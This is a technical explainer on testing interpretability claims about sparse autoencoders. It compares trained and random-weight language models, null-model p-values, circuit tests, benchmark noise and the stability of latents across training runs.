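The first result is the same failure that Heap and colleagues later found in larger models. Bricken and colleagues traced it to single-token latents, meaning latents whose most active token was the same in all 20 of their top examples. The shuffled network had more of these latents. They were also more consistent, often responding to the same token even at their weakest activations, which made them easy to predict. The shuffled network's other latents scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

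The test was also harder for latents that depend on context. Of the 60 passages in which Claude had to predict activations, 20 contained the latent's top tokens in other contexts. The description "the word *the*" is enough for a latent that is active on every "the". But if a latent is active on "the" only in texts about machine learning, a good description has to mention that topic, or Claude will predict activity on every "the".

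The trained network got higher human ratings partly because of how the scale was built. Three of the 14 possible points were for how well a latent's effect on the next token matched its interpretation. A shuffled network has no sensible effects on the next token, so its latents could score at most 11. Even a perfectly clear single-token latent from the shuffled network would have scored below the trained network's median of 12, so these ratings can't show which network's activations are easier to describe.

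The shuffled network is similarly bound to score at chance on the next-token test. But this test also distinguished latents from neurons within the trained network, so a high score requires both a trained network and units whose effects match their activations.

Bricken and colleagues also inspected the shuffled network's latents. Many responded to single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the token distribution alone does.

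### Model size, data or metric

Whether a comparison separates trained from random networks depends more on the metric than on model size. Bricken and colleagues used the same two networks and the same kind of text, and changing only the metric reversed the result. Model size doesn't explain the differences between comparisons, because the average automated score did not favor the trained network either in a one-layer transformer or in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

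Trained and random networks can also have similar whole-network averages on sparse probing. Ye and colleagues found this when they compared neurons, but an SAE could widen or narrow the gap.

Several SAEBench tests can only be used with a working model. RAVEL requires the model to complete sentences about cities, and the unlearning test requires it to answer exam questions. Any dictionary on a random network would fail both tests, because the network has no knowledge to edit or remove. Sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and a related test that also deletes latents need only the activations, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using the last two, even for trained networks.

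The data also matter because they determine how much can be inferred from the current token alone. In ordinary text, a latent for a frequent word is easy to describe and active often enough to help reconstruction. Board games are a harder test because a transcript lists the moves but never shows the board, so a network has to combine many moves to represent where the pieces are. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. Both have eight layers and 512 dimensions, so they are similar in size to Pythia-70M.

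Their first metric, coverage, starts from a list of facts such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess there are 768 facts about pieces on squares, and for Othello there are 128. For each fact, the metric finds the latent that best detects it and records the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the fact is true):

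F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the average of these best scores. Even a latent that is always active scores above zero on this metric. If a fact is true in a share p of positions, such a latent has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.4 for a fact that is true 25% of the time, but only about 0.04 for one that is true 2% of the time. A coverage of 0.4 could therefore be impressive for rare chess positions but no better than that of an always-active latent for common Othello ones.

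The second metric, board reconstruction, uses only latents with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games, then tests how well they reproduce the board in another 1,000 games. The precision filter excludes latents that are always active, unless the fact is nearly always true. A latent that detects only the move "Nf3" passes the filter, because a knight has just arrived on f3, but it misses the knight on every later turn. If the knight stays for 20 positions and the latent is active in one, its recall is 0.05 and its F1 is about 0.1.

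Token latents can still do well at the start of a chess game. A latent active on the opening characters of a transcript identifies all 32 pieces correctly, since they are in their starting positions. The floor is therefore low but not zero, and an SAE on a random network is a good way to measure it. Even in the trained game models, the researchers found that many latents reflected surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens.

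### Why random networks have sparse activations

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs work so well on random networks. The input may already consist of sparse combinations of features, which random layers preserve, or random layers may strengthen sparse structure and perhaps even create it.

For multiplication by a matrix, the first explanation follows directly from the algebra. Suppose that

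x = Dz + ε

where the columns of D are feature directions, z contains the features' strengths, most of them close to zero, and ε is a little Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W leaves the strengths z unchanged, turns each direction d into Wd, and changes the noise covariance to WΣWᵀ. For example, if x is 3 times a direction for French plus 2 times a direction for questions, Wx is 3 times the new French direction plus 2 times the new question direction. Even if W is completely random, an SAE could describe Wx with as few features as it needs for x, as long as W doesn't make different features' directions coincide.

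A transformer's input is an extreme case of this. We can write the current token as a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and the network multiplies this list by its embedding matrix. Exactly one feature, the token, is active, even if the embeddings are random. Each layer then adds to the residual stream, but the token's own vector remains part of the sum.

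This would also explain why so many latents in the random networks respond to a handful of unrelated words. A TopK SAE has to use 32 latents for every token, even where one would be enough. If activations depended only on the current token, 50,000 tokens would produce 1.6 million token-latent pairs. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B have 262,144 latents, so each latent would respond to about six tokens on average. For Pythia-70M, with 32,768 latents, the average would be about 49. Latents should therefore be easier to describe in the larger model, which fits the rise in AUROC with model size. The calculation is rough because it ignores context and assumes that the SAE uses all its latents, but the effect does not require the network to have learned anything.

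### Can random layers create sparse structure?

An MLP layer does more than multiply by a matrix, so the algebra alone doesn't show what happens there. Heap and colleagues therefore tested random MLPs on artificial data. They generated 256-dimensional inputs from 512 known features, with about five active in each input, and passed them through a random two-layer MLP with a ReLU. They did the same with Gaussian inputs that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and on the outputs.

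The researchers could compare the SAE's directions with the true features of the inputs, which the SAE recovered almost perfectly with a suitable sparsity penalty. They had no list of true features for the MLP's outputs, so they measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given explained variance. The SAEs were much sparser on the structured inputs than on the Gaussian ones. The difference was small after the MLP, and a random MLP seemed to produce activations that an SAE could reconstruct fairly sparsely, almost regardless of the input.

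Good sparse reconstruction doesn't prove that a random MLP's outputs contain sparse features. Random layers make the variances along different directions less equal, and activations with unequal variances are easier to compress even if they are Gaussian. A ReLU also never gives negative values, so its outputs have a nonzero average. For Gaussian inputs centered on zero and a network with no biases, this average vector accounts for about a third (1/π) of the outputs' mean squared length. An SAE can reproduce it with a latent that is always on, which would improve any score that measures error relative to squared length. A better control would be Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the MLP's outputs. If SAEs still did better on the MLP's outputs, the random MLP would have created structure beyond their mean and covariance.

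Heap and colleagues also tested real word vectors from GloVe, a widely used set. The gap between the word vectors and matching Gaussian data was smaller than for the artificial features, so the word vectors had less sparse structure by this measure. Passing either the word vectors or the Gaussian data through a random MLP again made sparse reconstruction easier.

This test leaves out repetition, which is probably the most important kind of structure. Each word appeared only once in the GloVe data, whereas common words recur in running text. A latent for "the" is much more useful in text where "the" may be one word in twenty than in a list of distinct words, where it is of little use. SAEs for fully re-randomized networks scored about as well as those for trained networks, even though re-randomized networks have no learned relations between embeddings. This suggests that repetition matters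 more than relations between word vectors.

The control supports this view. It has the same trained layers but no repeated token vectors, and its latents can't be described. If layers generally turned dense input into sparse activations, reconstruction in the control should have become easier with depth, as Heap and colleagues expected in theory, but the errors tended to grow. This isn't conclusive about random layers, because the control's layers are trained and its noise input is unlike their training data. Heap and colleagues leave open which of their two explanations matters more.

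### Is the SAE describing the random network correctly?

One can reasonably defend SAEs against these results. A random network's activations depend mostly on the current token. If an SAE finds a latent in layer 24 that is active only on "vegetables", that latent correctly describes the network's state, and a good method should get a high autointerpretability score here.

The entropy results support this defense. SAEs gave different latents for trained and random networks, so their output depends on the learned weights, unlike the saliency maps that hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the classifier. The problem was with the average AUROC, which did not reflect the difference between the latents.

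Heap and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only a transformer's embeddings, left its other weights random, and got some surprising capabilities. Random layers can evidently compute things that trained input and output embeddings can use, so it is less strange to find describable latents in a random network.

However, the defense doesn't apply to every latent the SAEs found. A latent for "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" probably results from how the SAE divides tokens among its latents, since there is no reason for the network to group these words. Even an accurate latent for "vegetables" describes something already in the text, not something the network learned.

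The same limit applies to trained networks. Of the eight listed latents from layers 0 to 12 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, five have an entropy below 0.1. Their high scores aren't evidence of learning, because random networks produce latents just as simple, but some of these latents might still reflect something the network learned. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for words beginning with the token "P" in a small dictionary split into several latents in a larger one, each for a different context and with different effects on the next token. Training larger dictionaries on both the trained and random networks could help show which latents reflect learning. In a trained network, single-token latents should often split by context into latents with sensible effects on the output, which a random network can't produce.

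## Turning a baseline into a test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts this story and produces a similar result with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and tested whether each principal component of each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. In 600 such tests, for example, about 30 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00008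 for 600 tests. The researchers expect that their correlations would not pass the corrected threshold.

Such a correction doesn't help if a score really is above chance but a random network would get it too. A network with random weights still preserves information about which words a review contains, and words like "terrible" predict the review's sentiment. To rule this out, we have to run the whole analysis on random networks and see how often they score as well as the trained one.

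### A p-value from null models

The paper turns this comparison into a p-value. If we analyze B null models in exactly the same way as the real one, then

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real network were just another draw from the null models, each of the B + 1 scores would be equally likely to be the highest, so the real network would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 3 null models, p can't fall below 0.25, however large the gap in scores. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 null models, and 0.01 takes 99.

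The null models have to vary in whatever the claim is about. To test the claim that training the network mattered, we need 19 random networks, each with its own SAE. Training 19 SAEs on one random network would only show how much SAEs vary. The researchers point out that many null models take little more compute than running the network, but this isn't true if each needs a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report that training one SAE for Gemma-2-2B takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so training 19 would take about nine and a half days on that GPU.

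Fewer runs are enough if both sides can be repeated, as in a comparison of trained and frozen SAEs. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, so if all three trained SAEs beat all three frozen ones, p is 1/20, or 0.05. With five on each side, the lowest possible p is 1/252. For a claim about the network, the trained side usually can't be repeated, because there is only one trained Gemma-2-2B.

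A low p-value shows only that the real network differs from the null models on this score, so it matters which null models we choose.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights redrawn at random | Did training the network matter? |
| One block of layers redrawn | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Do the individual coordinates matter? |
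| Partly trained network | Does the result depend on later training? |
| Labels shuffled | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |

Some baselines can't test certain claims. Rotating the residual stream takes little compute, but an SAE's loss stays the same if you rotate its weights too, so an SAE trained on the rotated activations should score about as well as the original. Rotation is a good test for claims about neurons. Shuffled labels are a weak baseline for claims about learning because a random network's activations are also related to the labels, so an untrained network could beat this baseline.

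### Probes compared with 100 random networks

The paper's appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 null models. For sentiment, the researchers trained linear probes on a dataset of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. This doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the test may have been too noisy to detect a real difference. Each probe had 768 coordinates and about 900 training sentences, so an unregularized linear classifier could fit almost any labels.

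For parts of speech, only the middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. The researchers caution that the other layers still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which the researchers take as confirmation that the network learns to represent space beyond what the embeddings contain. But the random layers had lost some of the embeddings' information, so the trained layers would have to beat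 45% to support that claim. Also, 25 standard deviations can be a small improvement if the null models hardly vary, and the paper describes this one as slight.

### Methods that can explain anything

Random networks can also show that a method is too flexible. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In the task with Alice, Bob and the snack, the algorithm might work out the order of the names and then choose the recipient. To find the part of the network's state that supposedly stores the order, a researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The researcher then replaces that part with its value from a sentence with the opposite order and checks whether the network switches to the other name. The score is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

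Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, such as that each layer preserves all the information about the input. It doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so they also trained some maps. On Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, nonlinear maps scored 100% on held-out sentences. Maps for the smallest trained models scored lower than maps for the random versions of those models.

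With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score. The same null model therefore counts against nonlinear maps and in favor of linear ones. The difference probably arises because training rewards the map for producing the algorithm's answers, so a powerful map can learn to compute much of the algorithm itself. Applying RAVEL to SAEs also involves some training, because a learned mask selects which latents to overwrite. Each baseline should therefore get its own trained mask.

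An explanation can beat every null model and still not be the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units, A and B, that both copy an on-off input, and an output that is on if either unit is on. Deleting either unit alone changes nothing, so a circuit with only A and one with only B both reproduce the behavior perfectly. We can tell them apart from the full mechanism by forcing one unit on while the input is off. If we force A on, the output turns on, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. The 24 transcoder latents for addition that seemed to have no effect may be backups of this kind.

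### Random circuits as a baseline

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built similar tests for circuits, which were sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. They compared each published circuit with 100 random ones to test whether it matched the full model's behavior better than at least 90% of all random circuits. To pass at the 5% level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

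They also varied the size of the random circuits. Two published circuits for GPT-2 small were significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. One of these circuits predicts who receives an object, and the other completes a year range with a later year. Two circuits from very small transformers beat random circuits with 30% of the connections, so chance seems unlikely to explain the performance of any of the four.

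The researchers used three stricter tests to check whether a circuit performs as well as the model, whether removing it destroys everything relevant to the task, and whether it needs all its connections. Two artificial circuits, known to be correct because programmers had built them into a transformer, passed all three tests, but the GPT-2 circuits passed none. About half the connections in the year circuit could be removed without making it less faithful to the model.

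To test for unnecessary connections in a circuit, Shi and colleagues added a random path to it and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of the new connections. This change is a baseline for how much a presumably useless connection matters. They compared each original connection with this baseline, using a Bonferroni correction. The same method should work for circuits made of latents. We could add latents at random, delete them one at a time, and require each original latent to matter more than the added ones.

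A circuit passes the first two strict tests if there is no statistically significant difference or dependence, so with little data almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real problems.

### Noise in the scores

Scores also vary when nothing about the dictionary changes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs that have each been scored once differ reliably only if the gap is larger than

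2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor of 2.78 would be 1.96 if we knew s exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate.

| Test | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing with five latents, 5 datasets | 0.003 | 0.012 |
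| Autointerpretability, 1,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last two tests have a more serious problem because they can rank a worse SAE above a better one. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears when researchers delete the latents most associated with one property. When they delete 500 latents, scores on both tests fall as the SAE trains, so an early version looks better than the finished one. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 latents. Researchers can easily catch such problems by scoring a few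 partly trained versions of the same SAE.

We can apply the thresholds to the probing result for frozen dictionaries, where the trained SAE scored 0.721 and the best frozen one 0.692, a gap of 0.029. Both scores are averages over three runs, which lowers the threshold from 0.035 for single evaluations to about 2.3 s, or 0.020. (The text of the audit gives 1.6 s for three runs, but its formula gives 2.3 s.) The gap is therefore probably too large to be measurement noise alone.

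But this threshold doesn't account for variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.026 for the trained SAEs and 0.014 for the frozen ones, both larger than the 0.009 from measurement. With three runs of each, the gap would have to be about 0.040 to be significant in their one-sided test. If the true gap is 0.029, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about eight runs of each.

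Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents in a single run and found a gap in autointerpretability of 0.02 (0.90 against 0.88). The threshold of 0.016 is for 1,000 latents. If noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the threshold for 200 latents is about 0.036, so the gap doesn't show which dictionary is better.

Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. When one latent was used for probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best for each seed. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction.

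The audit also includes two baselines that need no training. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a trained SAE. The score for probing with five latents stayed at about 0.86 and the autointerpretability score at 0.79, which confirms that these two scores don't depend on the decoder. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. It can fall below 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing, because a scrambled edit also damages attributes that should stay the same. The other baseline had random weights and a threshold chosen to match the trained SAE's L0. It scored 0.74 on probing, so only about a third of the trained SAE's lead over chance came from training. Because these baselines take so little compute, it is realistic to run 19 or even 99 null models.

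### Latents that reappear

Training several SAEs also lets researchers check whether the same latents reappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

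Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. Two for Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. The pairing method makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matched each latent to its nearest neighbor and got almost the same matched set as with one-to-one pairing.

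Something in the data or the network must have determined the shared latents, because the best of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. Many of the latents that weren't shared were also easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 in detection, but the latent's cosine with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A good description is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same latent.

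Stability also depends on the SAE's type and width. ReLU SAEs shared more latents than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity, and larger dictionaries shared fewer. Two dictionaries should therefore have the same width when we compare their stability, and they also need different starting weights. According to Paulo and Belrose, an earlier study matched latents between neighboring layers of Gemma, but the SAEs had all started from the same random seed, which could have produced some of the matches.

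Stability adds evidence that the average scores can't provide, that a latent isn't an accident of its starting weights. But stability doesn't show that the network uses the latent. Principal components and token tables come out the same every time, and an SAE might also repeatedly find the same single-token latents in a random network. Li therefore suggests reporting how many matched pairs have nearly the same effect on the model's output, alongside how many have similar directions.

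### A matched procedure

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who argues from standard scores that a new kind of SAE has learned meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE. Draw the frozen decoder's directions from the activations' covariance, and the other two baselines' directions uniformly.
2. Score the new SAE and all three baselines on every measure used in the argument.
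3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each measure separately, without combining them into one pass or fail.

This is a good minimum for claims about learned directions, but other claims need other baselines.

| Claim | Baseline | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The description is shorter | Gaussian code based on the covariance, at equal error | The sample of text |
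| The parts are easier to describe than neurons | Neurons split by sign and thresholded | The sample of units, drawn from the whole activation range |
| Learning the directions helped | Frozen dictionaries | The training of both dictionaries |
| Training the network produced the parts | Networks with random weights | The random network and its SAE |
| The network uses the parts | Edits to equally many random latents or neurons | The choice of random units, and the training of the dictionary |

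The dictionary and its baseline should have the same width and L0, use the same text, and get the same amount of tuning. When L0 is equal, the errors usually differ, so it helps to compare them again at equal error or to convert the difference into bits. We also have to repeat, for each baseline, every choice we made for the real dictionary. If we report the best of 26 layers for a trained network, we have to report the best of 26 for every random one.

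The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap and the number of tests. Three runs per side are enough for explained variance, which hardly varies between runs, but not for one-latent probing. Rank-based p-values quickly become impractical as the number of tests grows. With 30 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0017, and reaching it would take 599 null models. It is better to choose one main score before running anything and treat the rest as exploratory.

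Results will often be mixed, and an interval for each difference is then more informative than significance stars. The table gives these intervals for the BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They are calculated here from the means and standard deviations that Korznikov and colleagues report for three runs, assuming roughly normal scores.

| Score | Trained | Best frozen baseline | 95% interval for the trained SAE's lead |
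|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 (soft-frozen decoder) | 0.065 to 0.069 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 (frozen decoder) | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.728 (soft-frozen decoder) | −0.11 to 0.09 |

The trained SAE clearly reconstructs better. The other two comparisons are undecided, including the one on RAVEL, where the averages are almost equal. These data can't rule out a true lead of 0.09, which would be about 40% of the trained SAE's margin over an edit that does nothing. To call the two dictionaries equal to within 0.02, for example, we would need enough seeds for the whole interval to fall between −0.02 and 0.02.
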